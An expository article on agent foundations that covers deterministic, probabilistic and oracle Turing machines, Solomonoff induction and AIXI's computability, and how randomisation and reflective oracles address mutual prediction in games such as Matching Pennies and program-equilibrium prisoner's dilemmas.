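# Randomised and oracle machines as models of agents and environments

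## Agents, environments and Turing machines

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what an idealised agent could know, predict and decide with unlimited computing time. Researchers in the field often write both the agent and its world as programs, because questions about knowledge then become questions about what one program can compute about another. The standard formal model of a program is the Turing machine, which is deterministic. This model works well when the world is simpler than the agent, but not when the world contains reasoners as powerful as the agent. For that case, researchers use randomised machines, which flip coins, and oracle machines, which consult an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Both kinds of machine draw on older ideas from reinforcement learning, computability theory and game theory.

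### The interaction cycle

At each time step t, an agent chooses an action aₜ and its environment responds with a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions drive motors and send data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

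A policy is a function that takes a history and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment is a function that takes a history and the latest action and gives a probability for each possible next percept. Multiplying these probabilities along a history gives the probability that this agent in this environment produces that history. The next percept may depend on the whole past, whereas much of reinforcement learning assumes that it depends only on the latest observation and action. The environment may also contain traps that the agent cannot escape by any later action.

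The agent's aim is reward, but over an endless run the sum of rewards can be infinite, and then it no longer ranks one policy above another. Researchers therefore give the reward at step t a discount weight γₜ, chosen so that all the weights together have a finite sum. The commonest choice is geometric, γₜ = γᵗ for some constant γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the first 44 steps carry about 99% of the total weight, so an agent that plans only that far ahead loses very little. The value of a policy after a given history is the expected discounted reward still to come, divided by the discount weight still to come:

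V = E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …] / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …)

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does the value. A policy is optimal in an environment if no other policy has a higher value after any history. If rewards are bounded and the agent has finitely many actions and percepts, a deterministic optimal policy exists.

The cycle places the agent outside its environment, and the two interact only through actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It is accurate for a chess program but false for a physical agent, which is part of its world and runs on that world's matter.

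### Turing machines, halting and oracles

A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a finite table specifies what the head writes, which way it moves, which state comes next and whether the machine stops, so the same input always leads to the same run. Alan Turing described these machines in 1936. Although they are simple, they can carry out any algorithm. Since the table is finite, one can write it as a string of symbols. A universal Turing machine reads such a string and simulates the machine it describes, so programs can take other programs as input.

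A program can also work on its own text. Stephen Kleene proved this in 1938, and the result bears the name of the recursion theorem. Let F be any program that takes a program text and an input x. Then there is a program p that does on input x exactly what F does on p and x, as if someone had handed F the source code of p. The construction is short:

- For any text q, let S(q) be the text of the program "on input x, run q on the pair q and x".
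- Write a program G that, on the pair q and x, works out S(q) and then runs F on S(q) and x. Let g be the text of G.
- Take p = S(g). On input x, p runs G on g and x, G runs F on S(g) and x, and S(g) is p.

Programmers know the same trick from quines, programs whose only output is their own source code.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given machine halts on a given input. No program solves it in every case. Suppose that a program H did. By the recursion theorem, there is a program p that obtains its own source code, runs H on it, and then loops if H predicts that p halts, and halts if H predicts that p loops. H is therefore wrong about p, which contradicts the assumption.

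An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can query an outside device and receive each answer in one step. Theorists use the device to measure how far a problem is from being computable, so it need not be buildable. A halting oracle determines whether any ordinary Turing machine halts. But if H and p can both use the halting oracle, the argument above applies unchanged, so no machine with a halting oracle can decide which machines with a halting oracle halt. A stronger oracle can, but the machines that use it have a still harder halting problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this endless hierarchy with the reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that use that same oracle.

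### Levels of computability

Many quantities in this field cannot be computed exactly, and it matters how far from computable they are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of computability for a function f that assigns a number to each string x.

A function f is computable if some Turing machine, given x, returns f(x) exactly, as one can for the length of x. A function f is estimable if some program, given x and a positive whole number k, returns a value within 1/k of f(x). The square root of the length of x is estimable. When x has length 2, the value is √2, which no finite decimal equals, but a program can compute it to as many digits as required. Many authors also call estimable functions computable, and a "computable environment" is usually one whose probabilities are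 estimable.

A function f is lower semicomputable if some program produces estimates that never decrease and converge to f(x), even if the size of the error is unknown at every stage. For example, let f(x) be 1 if the program x halts and 0 if it runs for ever. A second program can approximate f by simulating x, reporting 0 while x runs and 1 once x halts. A report of 1 is final, but there is no general way to tell whether a report of 0 will later change to 1.

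The estimates for a limit computable function need only converge, and they may go up and down as they do. For example, let f(x, y) be 1 if program x halts and program y does not, and 0 otherwise. One can estimate f by simulating both programs and outputting 1 whenever x has halted and y is still running, and 0 at all other times. This estimate can rise from 0 to 1 and later drop back to 0. The function f is not lower semicomputable. If it were, one could choose an x that halts and wait for the estimate from below to pass one half, which would prove that y never halts. Running y alongside would then solve the halting problem.

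Limit computability is the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach. Leike compares it to an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any moment for a provisional answer. A yes-or-no function is limit computable exactly when a program with a halting oracle can compute it. If a function has a program whose estimates converge, a second program can use the oracle after each step to check whether a search for a later change of estimate would ever halt. Once the answer is no, the current estimate is the true value. Conversely, an ordinary program can imitate the halting oracle by simulating each machine for k steps and guessing "never halts" if it is still running. An oracle computation that ends makes only finitely many queries, so for large enough k every guess in it is right.

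### Semimeasures, Solomonoff induction and dominance

A predictor of sequences assigns to each finite string x the probability ν(x) that the sequence begins with x. If a sequence of bits always continues, then ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1). But a program may stop producing output, and then the sum can be smaller than ν(x). For example, a machine that prints 1 and then loops forever without printing again has ν(1) = 1 but ν(10) = ν(11) = 0. A semimeasure allows for this by requiring only that ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1) and that the empty string has probability at most 1.

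Theorists accept the lost probability because no program can determine in advance which machines will stop producing output. Keeping all the machines makes them easy to list. If each machine receives random bits as input, this list is also a list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures.

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to predict with every such hypothesis at once. In one standard form his mixture is

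M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

where the sum runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν on a fixed universal machine. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. After the string x, the predicted probability of a next symbol a is M(xa)/M(x), and hypotheses that gave x little probability count for correspondingly little. M is lower semicomputable, because one can run all the machines in parallel and add up their contributions as they come in. The predictions are only limit computable: they are ratios, and a rising estimate of M(x) pulls the ratio down.

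The mixture is useful because of a property called dominance. A distribution Q dominates a distribution P if there is a constant c > 0 such that Q(x) ≥ c · P(x) for every finite string x. If P gives probability 1 to a single infinite sequence, then each time Q's most likely next symbol is wrong, Q gave the correct symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability Q assigns to the sequence so far at least halves. That probability never falls below c, so Q makes at most log₂(1/c) such errors. If P is random, a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins ensures that, with probability 1 under P, Q's probabilities for the entire rest of the sequence converge to P's.

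M dominates every hypothesis ν in its sum, because the term for ν alone contributes 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x). Solomonoff's predictor therefore makes at most 100 mistakes in total on a deterministic sequence with a 100-bit description. The choice of universal machine changes description lengths, and so this bound, by at most a constant, although the constant can be large.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the idea from prediction to action. It replaces M with a mixture ξ over all lower semicomputable environments, again weighting each environment ν by 2^(−K(ν)), and follows a policy with the highest value in ξ. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives a one-line definition of a version with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Each program q that reproduces the percepts so far, given the actions so far, counts as a possible world with weight 2^(−ℓ(q)),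 where ℓ(q) is its length. For each possible future, AIXI adds up the rewards from now until step m. It then works through the remaining steps in order, averaging over the possible percepts and taking the maximum over the possible actions.

Dominance carries over from prediction, but it guarantees less. Leike proves that in any environment in the class, AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. No comparable result holds for actions it never takes. Leike constructs a "dogmatic" prior that puts most of its weight on environments where any departure from some arbitrary policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as that policy yields tolerable reward, AIXI follows it and never learns that the true environment has no such punishment. An unlucky choice of universal machine can therefore leave AIXI with a poor policy forever, whereas it causes Solomonoff's predictor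 only a bounded number of errors.

AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. Leike found that exact AIXI is by default not even limit computable, although Hutter had earlier described it as such. The difficulty comes from ties between actions. Choosing between two equally good actions is trivial, but establishing that their values are exactly equal is harder than finding the larger of two unequal values. A policy that only has to come within some fixed ε > 0 of the optimal value avoids this test and is limit computable.

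### Other agents and Nash equilibrium

The same model covers several agents because, for any one agent, the others' policies and the rules that connect them all form a single environment. Game theorists study the same situation, but say "player" for agent, "strategy" for policy and "payoff" for reward. Their central idea is the Nash equilibrium, which consists of one strategy for each player, such that no player could raise their own expected payoff by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, a player might gain by switching, but by at most ε.

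An equilibrium can be bad for every player. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of the two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Wyeth and colleagues observe that if the rules of the game and the other players' strategies are computable, one Turing machine can simulate them together, so the resulting environment belongs to the class over which AIXI mixes. AIXI itself is not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI generally falls outside that class.

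## Why deterministic machines cannot model agents that predict each other

When two agents interact, each may have to predict the other. If the agents are programs A and B, then A has to compute the output of B while B computes the output of A. Deterministic Turing machines cannot do this in general, even with unlimited running time or a halting oracle.

### Programs that simulate each other

Suppose that programs A and B each have the other's source code. The recursion theorem allows this for a pair of programs, just as it allows one program to have its own code. The obvious way for A to predict B is to run B and wait for the result, and B can do the same with A. If both do this, A runs a copy of B, which runs a copy of A, and so on, and no copy ever returns a result. Neither program can halt, because A would have to take more steps than B to complete a run of B, and B would have to take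 more steps than A for the same reason. The same problem arises in a longer circle, in which A runs B, B runs C and C runs A.

The regress also arises in practical machine learning. Some recent algorithms estimate how an agent's actions will change what the other agents learn. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that these algorithms often implicitly assume that the other agents make no such estimate. This assumption stops the regress after one step, but it is false whenever two agents run the same algorithm.

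A can sometimes predict what B will do without simulating it. If B's code begins with an instruction to print "heads" and stop, A can read the outcome from the code. A might also notice that B's code is identical to its own and conclude that B will do whatever A does. Even mutual simulation can halt if each program randomly skips it some of the time. So the regress rules out only one method of prediction, and a general argument has to cover every method.

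### Matching Pennies with known source code

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the choices agree, and the mismatcher wins a dollar if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are deterministic Turing machines with unlimited computing power, and that each knows the exact state of the world before play, including the other's source code. Suppose also that each player correctly predicts the other's choice, by whatever method, and picks the action that would win against the predicted choice.

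Because the machines are deterministic, the initial state of the world settles one definite action for each of them. The game must therefore end in one of four ways:

| Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Player who loses | What that player should have played |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | mismatcher | tails |
| heads | tails | matcher | tails |
| tails | tails | mismatcher | heads |
| tails | heads | matcher | heads |

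Every row contradicts the assumptions. In the first, both agents play heads, but the mismatcher would foresee the matcher's heads and play tails. That leads to the second row, where the matcher would foresee tails and play tails too. The third and fourth rows fail in the same way, and the fourth leads back to the first.

The argument requires only that each player has a single definite action. It therefore applies to any method of prediction, including simulation and mathematical proof, and to players that are not Turing machines. A faster computer makes no difference. Real pairs of programs can finish a game of Matching Pennies, but in every such pair at least one player predicts wrongly, makes no prediction or fails to act on its prediction.

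In many games, deterministic players can predict each other without contradiction. If both players win when their choices match, two players who choose heads have predicted each other correctly and responded well. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does best by defecting whatever it predicts. Matching Pennies shows only that no deterministic method of mutual prediction works in every game.

Economists had met the problem much earlier. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) imagined that players exchange their Gödel numbers, which encode their complete designs, before the game. A universal Turing machine can then work out what the opposing machines will do, but it cannot predict them perfectly while taking part in the game. In this sense, Binmore wrote, "perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal". The restriction applies only to participants. If both machines halt, a spectator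 can run them and read off the result, because neither player's choice depends on the spectator's prediction.

### Why a halting oracle only moves the problem

Suppose the matcher can query a halting oracle and the mismatcher is an ordinary machine. The matcher asks the oracle whether the mismatcher halts, runs it if so, and copies its choice, so the matcher wins every time. Even with the matcher's source code, the mismatcher cannot carry out the oracle queries in that code.

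If the mismatcher has the same halting oracle as the matcher, the contradiction in the table returns. As Fallenstein and colleagues note, a machine with a halting oracle cannot in general predict another machine that has one. A stronger oracle would restore the matcher's advantage, but only until the mismatcher had it too. At each level, either one player is more powerful than the other or the two cannot reliably predict each other.

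An oracle that gives one definite answer to each question cannot correctly predict every machine that consults it, even if it may answer either way about machines that never halt. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers such an oracle, which accepts questions about machines that use the oracle itself. If a machine outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must report that output, but if the machine runs for ever, the oracle may report either number. As in the halting problem, the contradiction comes from a machine that does the opposite of what is predicted. This machine asks the oracle what it will itself output, then returns the other number. It always halts, so the oracle must report its output correctly, but either report would be wrong. Reflective oracles therefore drop the assumption that the oracle gives one definite answer.

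### Why the best predictor is more powerful than its hypotheses

A predictor that learns from experience starts with a class of hypotheses and updates on what it observes, so it does not need other agents' source code. But it still has to be more powerful than the things it predicts.

Solomonoff's mixture M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give a short proof that no program can compute its predictions:

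1. Suppose that some program could. Use it to build a sequence one bit at a time. If M gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
2. M gives each bit of this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first t bits together a probability of at most 2^(−t).
3. The sequence is now computable, so it is one of the hypotheses in M and has some weight w > 0. By dominance, M gives the first t bits a probability of at least w, however large t is. If w is 2^(−100), the contradiction arrives at bit 101.

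Approximating M's predictions does not avoid the problem. A program that computed them to within 0.1 could always find a next bit to which M gives a probability of at most 0.6. M would then give the first t bits a probability of at most 0.6^t, which also shrinks to zero as t grows.

The proof relies on the fact that any machine that can compute the predictor can also compute the sequence that defeats it. The same is true of machines that share a deterministic oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) states the general result for any deterministic oracle A. If the hypotheses are all the semimeasures that machines with A can approximate from below, one of them dominates all the others. Machines with A can approximate its predictions in the limit but cannot compute them. Machines with a stronger oracle A′, which solves the halting problem for machines with A, can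 compute them. But anyone who has A′ will also want to consider hypotheses that use A′, and machines with A′ cannot compute the best predictor for that larger class.

Choosing a smaller class of hypotheses does not bring the predictor inside the class either. Suppose the hypotheses are all programs that produce each new bit within a million steps. A computable predictor can dominate all of them, but it needs roughly a million steps per bit or more. If it were much faster, a program could run it, output the bit it rated less likely, and still finish in time. The class would then contain a sequence that defeats the predictor, so the predictor could not dominate the class.

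### How far AIXI lies outside its own class

AIXI chooses actions as well as making predictions, and Leike and Hutter use a similar construction to prove that it is not computable, whichever universal machine defines it. Suppose a program computes AIXI's policy. Another program can then run an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment is computable, so it has some weight w > 0 in AIXI's mixture.

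In this environment, AIXI follows its own policy and so receives no reward. Its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, 0, and eventually falls below w. But the environment is deterministic and has predicted every percept so far, so its weight in the mixture is still at least w. Since departing from the policy has value 1 in that environment, AIXI estimates the value of departing to be at least w, which is more than it expects from continuing. AIXI would therefore depart from AIXI's policy, which is a contradiction.

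This alone does not put AIXI outside its class, because the class contains all lower semicomputable environments, not just the computable ones. Leike and Hutter show that the wider class still excludes it. AIXI takes one definite action after each history. If a program could approximate the probabilities of its actions from below, one could wait until the estimate for some action passed 1/2, and that would have to be the action AIXI takes. AIXI's policy would then be computable, which it is not. The class therefore excludes an environment that passes the agent's actions to a second AIXI as percepts and shows the agent the second AIXI's replies, even though this is about the simplest world with another AIXI in it.

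Exact AIXI lies further outside the class than nearly optimal AIXI because actions can tie in value. A halting oracle is enough for near-optimality, but Leike and Hutter's method for exact optimality needs an oracle one level higher.

Leike and Hutter's proof that exact AIXI is not limit computable applies to Hutter's original definition of value, which counts only futures in which the percepts never stop. An agent that follows this definition can make odd choices, such as preferring a reward of 0.01 followed by an endless future with no further reward to a reward of 1 after which the environment ends. Leike and Hutter prefer a definition that counts every reward the agent receives. For that version, they prove that the higher oracle is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

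Even a near-optimal version of AIXI falls outside AIXI's own class of environments. For one specially built universal machine, Leike and Hutter prove that any policy within 1/9 of the optimal value solves the halting problem. The machine gives a large weight to an environment that names a program n and then offers two actions. One action brings reward 1/2 for ever. The other makes the environment run n, after which the agent receives reward 1 for ever if n halts and no further percepts if it doesn't. The values of the two actions always differ by at least 1/8, so a policy within 1/9 of optimal must choose the better one, and its choice reveals whether n halts.

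Settling for a policy within ε of optimal otherwise gives up little. Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *On the Computability of AIXI* that ε can shrink towards zero at any computable rate as the agent gains experience, and the policy remains limit computable.

Being outside the class matters because the guarantees for Bayesian prediction assume that the truth is inside it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found an actual failure in a variant of AIXI that uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict its own actions along with its percepts. The agent's policy is harder to compute than any hypothesis in the mixture, so no hypothesis describes the whole history. In their test environment, each percept repeats the action before it. They proved that for some sequence of actions, the probability that the agent assigns to the correct percepts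 shrinks to zero, so it never properly learns this simple rule.

The result is weaker than it sounds because Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary pick the actions, and they do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also found a partial remedy, which is to rescale the predictions so that they add up to 1. The agent then learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions.

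### The case for equal power

AIXI is always more powerful than the environments it considers. *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that real agents are part of their environment, so they cannot be more powerful than it is. The remedy is to describe the agent and the environment with machines of the same kind, which consult the same oracle. The agent's hypotheses can then include worlds that contain other agents as powerful as itself.

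Game theorists avoid the contradiction in Matching Pennies by letting players randomise, but their games come with an explicit list of players. Fallenstein and colleagues argue that players in the real world are physical objects, no more special than rocks or clouds. If the environment can run programs as powerful as the agent, it can contain opponents just as it contains other objects, and nobody has to list them in advance.

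One can object that assuming an agent is equal to its world is no more realistic than assuming it is superior. A real agent is far smaller than its world and only roughly predicts the few things that matter to it, so a paradox about perfect prediction may seem irrelevant. Researchers who work on these models concede much of this. Fallenstein and colleagues end their 2015 talk by admitting that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real systems will have to predict one another while uncertain about mathematical facts. Wyeth and Hutter regard the need for unlimited computing power as the main serious limitation of the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle.

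The defence of assuming unlimited computing power is that it separates two reasons an agent may fail to predict its rivals. The agent may lack computing power, or the behaviour it has to predict may depend on its own prediction, which is a form of self-reference. Chess is hard only because computing power is limited, since a program with enough of it could search every line of play. But when two players of Matching Pennies each predict the other, the contradiction remains however much computing power they have. A realistic agent faces both problems at once, and Fallenstein and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model with unlimited computing power could help to tell which failures come from which problem.

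There is also evidence that even rough prediction is not always possible. Nachbar (1996) studied repeated games in which each player responds optimally to its beliefs about the other, and found a potential conflict between optimising and learning to predict. Foster and Young, in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, proved the stronger result that in some games, perfectly rational players who do not know each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. While a player is trying to predict its opponent's next move, it must also move itself, and the opponent may see that move and change its plans.

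## What coin flips add to a Turing machine

The contradiction in Matching Pennies requires each player to have one definite action. A player that tosses a coin has no definite action until the coin lands, so a natural change to the model is to let machines randomise. Coin tosses let programs behave in new ways, but not answer any question that ordinary programs cannot.

### Output probabilities

A probabilistic Turing machine is a Turing machine with one extra tape, which holds an endless sequence of random bits. Each bit is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, independently of the others, and the machine reads the next one whenever it needs a coin flip. All the randomness is on this tape, so two runs with the same input and the same bits are identical.

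Wyeth and colleagues write λ_T(α|x) for the probability that machine T, on input x, outputs the symbol α and nothing else. Usually x is a history and α is the next action or percept. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it.

Fair coins can produce probabilities such as 1/3. Suppose a machine reads two random bits, outputs 1 if they are 00, outputs 0 if they are 01 or 10, and starts again if they are 11. Each round outputs 1 with probability 1/4 and ends the run with probability 3/4, so the machine outputs 1 with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. It runs forever only if every bit is 1, which has probability 0. Any machine that produces 1/3 from fair coins must have at least one endless run. If a machine halts on every possible sequence of bits, it never reads more than some fixed number n of them, so its output probabilities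 are all multiples of 2^(−n), and 1/3 is not such a multiple.

Other machines run forever with positive probability, so their output probabilities sum to less than 1. For example, a machine might read one bit, output 1 if the bit is 1, and otherwise loop forever. It outputs 1 with probability 1/2, never outputs 0, and runs forever with probability 1/2. An output that is not a single valid symbol also counts as a failure. In general, λ_T is therefore a semimeasure.

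No program can always tell whether a machine loses probability, meaning that its output probabilities sum to less than 1. For any program n, there is a machine that outputs 0 if its first random bit is 0, and otherwise runs n and outputs 1 if n halts. This machine's output probabilities sum to 1 if n halts and to 1/2 if it doesn't, so a program that could always tell these cases apart would solve the halting problem.

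### Which probabilities a machine can have

Wyeth and colleagues prove that some probabilistic Turing machine produces next symbols with probabilities ν(α|x) exactly when those probabilities are lower semicomputable, meaning that an algorithm can approximate them from below with estimates that converge to them. The proof has to show how to compute such estimates for a given machine and how to build a machine from given estimates.

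For the first half, we can treat the possible bit sequences as a tree that splits in two at every flip. A program can run the machine along every branch to greater and greater depth. Whenever a run halts after reading l bits, the program adds 2^(−l), the probability of those bits, to its estimate for that run's output. The estimates never fall, and since the program eventually finds every run that halts, they converge to the true probabilities. For the machine that outputs 1 with probability 1/3, the estimates are 1/4 after two flips, 5/16 after four and 21/64 after six.

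For the second half, suppose that symbol 1 should have probability 1/3 and symbol 0 probability 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for never halting. Suppose we have only a program whose estimates rise towards these values: 1/4, 5/16, 21/64 and so on for symbol 1, and 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on for symbol 0. The new machine treats its random bits as the binary digits of a number r between 0 and 1. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, from left to right. Each time the estimate for a symbol rises, the machine gives that symbol the next interval, with a length equal to the rise.

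| Round | New interval for symbol 1 | New interval for symbol 0 | Length covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 to 9/16 | 9/16 to 11/16 | 11/16 |
| 3 | 11/16 to 45/64 | 45/64 to 49/64 | 49/64 |

Each new bit halves the range in which r can lie. Once the range fits inside one interval, the machine outputs that interval's symbol and halts. The bits 00 place r between 0 and 1/4, so the machine outputs 1. The bits 01 lead to output 0. The bits 10 do not determine the output, but 1000 places r between 1/2 and 9/16. The machine then outputs 1 once round 2 has created that interval.

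If the first three bits are 111, then r is at least 7/8, but the intervals never reach past 5/6, so the machine waits forever. In the long run, the intervals for symbol 1 have total length 1/3 and those for symbol 0 have total length 1/2, so r falls in them with those probabilities.

Someone who knew the three fractions could write a simpler program. The construction is needed when only the rising estimates are available. For example, symbol 1 might have probability 1/2 if a program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. The machine simulates n while it reads bits, and creates the interval for symbol 1 only if n halts.

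Leonid Levin split up the line in his thesis long before the idea was used for agents. The thesis appeared in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010). *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015), a survey, gives the version for a machine with no input and a single output. Numbers p₀, p₁, p₂, … are the output probabilities of such a machine exactly when they are lower semicomputable and sum to at most 1. Wyeth and colleagues in effect apply this result separately after every history x.

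The theorem concerns next-symbol probabilities, and the predictions of Solomonoff's M are only limit computable, so the theorem does not supply a machine that draws the next symbol as M would. But machines that write endless output can sample M. *Degrees of randomized computability* (2021) cites a theorem of Alexander Zvonkin and Levin that every lower semicomputable semimeasure has a probabilistic algorithm that samples it.

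If a machine halts with probability 1, its output probabilities are estimable as well as lower semicomputable. The true probabilities sum to 1, so once the estimates from below sum to more than 0.99, each is within 0.01 of its true value. This test fails if the machine has a positive probability of never halting, because a low sum may be due either to estimates that are still too low or to runs that never halt.

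### What randomness does not add

In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro asked whether a machine with a random element can compute anything that a deterministic machine cannot. For fair coins, they proved that it cannot.

Suppose a probabilistic machine answers every question of some kind correctly with probability above 1/2. A deterministic program can explore the tree of flips, add up the probability of each answer, and stop when one answer's total passes 1/2. That answer must be correct. Coin flips therefore do not let a machine solve the halting problem, even though random guessing is right about each program half the time. The deterministic program may be far slower, since 50 flips give about 10¹⁵ branches, but running time does not affect whether a problem is computable.

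Accepting a much smaller chance of success does not make uncomputable problems computable either. Suppose only 1% of endless bit sequences lead the machine to answer every question correctly. By Lebesgue's density theorem, the chance of complete success is above 1/2 after some finite string of opening bits. A deterministic program can contain that string as fixed data and add up each answer's probability over the remaining flips. We may not know which string to use, but the program exists, so the answers are computable.

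A Turing machine that prints its coin flips forever will, with probability 1, print a sequence that no deterministic machine can compute, because there are only countably many programs. But nobody can choose which sequence it prints. If a machine with coin flips has a positive probability of printing a particular infinite sequence, that sequence is computable.

It matters that the coin is fair, or at least that its probability of heads is computable. De Leeuw and his co-authors pointed out that if this probability is uncomputable, a machine can work out its digits by flipping the coin often enough. Those digits could encode the answers to the halting problem, in which case the coin would in effect be an oracle.

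### Strategies, worlds and hypotheses

A program that can flip coins can play a mixed strategy, which leaves some actions to chance. A mismatcher that tosses a fair coin wins half its games on average against any opponent, even one with a halting oracle and a copy of the mismatcher's source code, because its choice depends on a bit that is not in the code.

Coin flips also let programs represent noisy worlds and other agents that randomise, so Wyeth and colleagues use probabilistic machines for both players and games. A single machine can still simulate one player's whole environment. If everyone sees every move, that machine needs only one sample from each of the other players' machines and one from the game's, and doesn't have to calculate any action's probability. If some moves are hidden, it has to average over what the player cannot see. It can do this if the players' machines halt with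 probability 1, because their action probabilities are then estimable.

Random choice also gives a simple way to build a mixture of hypotheses. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* uses it to prove a form of dominance for machines with a single output. If all such machines are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a universal machine can flip a coin until the first heads and then run machine i, where i is the number of flips. It runs machine 10 with probability 1/1024, so it gives every output at least 1/1024 of the probability that machine 10 gives it. This mixture is itself a probabilistic machine, so it belongs to the class it dominates.

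The trick does not work directly for predicting a sequence one symbol at a time. If the universal machine drew a new hypothesis for every symbol, it would have to draw machine 10 every time, and after t symbols the guarantee would shrink to (1/1024)^t, which is too weak for dominance. M avoids this by reweighting its hypotheses after every symbol, but this makes its predictions harder to compute.

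### Programs that cooperate by simulating each other

Coins can also end the regress that arises when two programs simulate each other. In a program game, each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

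A program can sustain cooperation by cooperating if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defecting otherwise. An extra space in one copy makes both defect. Running the opponent's program and copying its choice would be more robust, but two programs that do this to each other never halt.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a small change. With some small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. He likens it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

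When two copies meet, each simulated copy may start another simulation, but every level has a chance ε of being the last. The average number of levels, counting the first, is therefore 1/ε. If ε is 0.05, the average is 20 levels, and fewer than one run in a hundred goes deeper than 100. The innermost copy cooperates, and each copy above it does the same, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

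To see why an opponent would want to cooperate, suppose it does so with probability c. It receives the same input whether it is in a simulation or in the real game, so it cannot behave well only in the simulation. Oesterheld's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. With these payoffs, a player gains 3 if the other cooperates and 1 if it defects itself, so the opponent expects

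3(ε + (1 − ε)c) + (1 − c) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c

The opponent's expected payoff rises with c as long as ε is below 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit. When ε is 0.05, an opponent gets 3 by always cooperating and 1.15 by always defecting.

The program loses a little against an opponent that always defects. It cooperates 5% of the time and gets nothing in those games, so it averages 0.95 instead of the 1 it would earn by always defecting. Reducing ε to 0.01 cuts the loss to 0.01 but raises the average depth to 100 levels. Interviewing Oesterheld in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) called the long back-and-forth a little wasteful. Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the number of levels at random and skip the simulations.

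Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that deterministic programs can cooperate without simulating each other. Each program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other will cooperate, and a theorem of logic ensures that two copies find one. Such a program loses nothing to a program that always defects, but it may be unable to prove anything about an opponent such as a large neural network, which Oesterheld's program could simply run. Oesterheld proved in 2022 that the two kinds of program also cooperate with each other.

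Both also cooperate with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally. Oesterheld's program scores 3 against such an opponent, but would score 4 by defecting. Filan thought this sad, since much of the world is made of objects that don't respond to anyone's strategy. Oesterheld was less sure, because a player might sometimes submit an unconditional cooperator and sometimes a program that punishes anyone who would exploit the cooperator.

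Simulation with coins even comes close to solving Matching Pennies. Let each player choose heads outright with probability 0.05, and otherwise simulate the other once. The matcher copies the simulated choice and the mismatcher reverses it. If m and n are the matcher's and mismatcher's probabilities of heads, then

m = 0.05 + 0.95n and n = 0.05 + 0.95(1 − m)

so m is about 0.526 and n about 0.501. No opponent can win more than 50.1% of its games against either program. Tossing a fair coin would work just as well, but these programs get close to the equilibrium without anyone having to calculate it.

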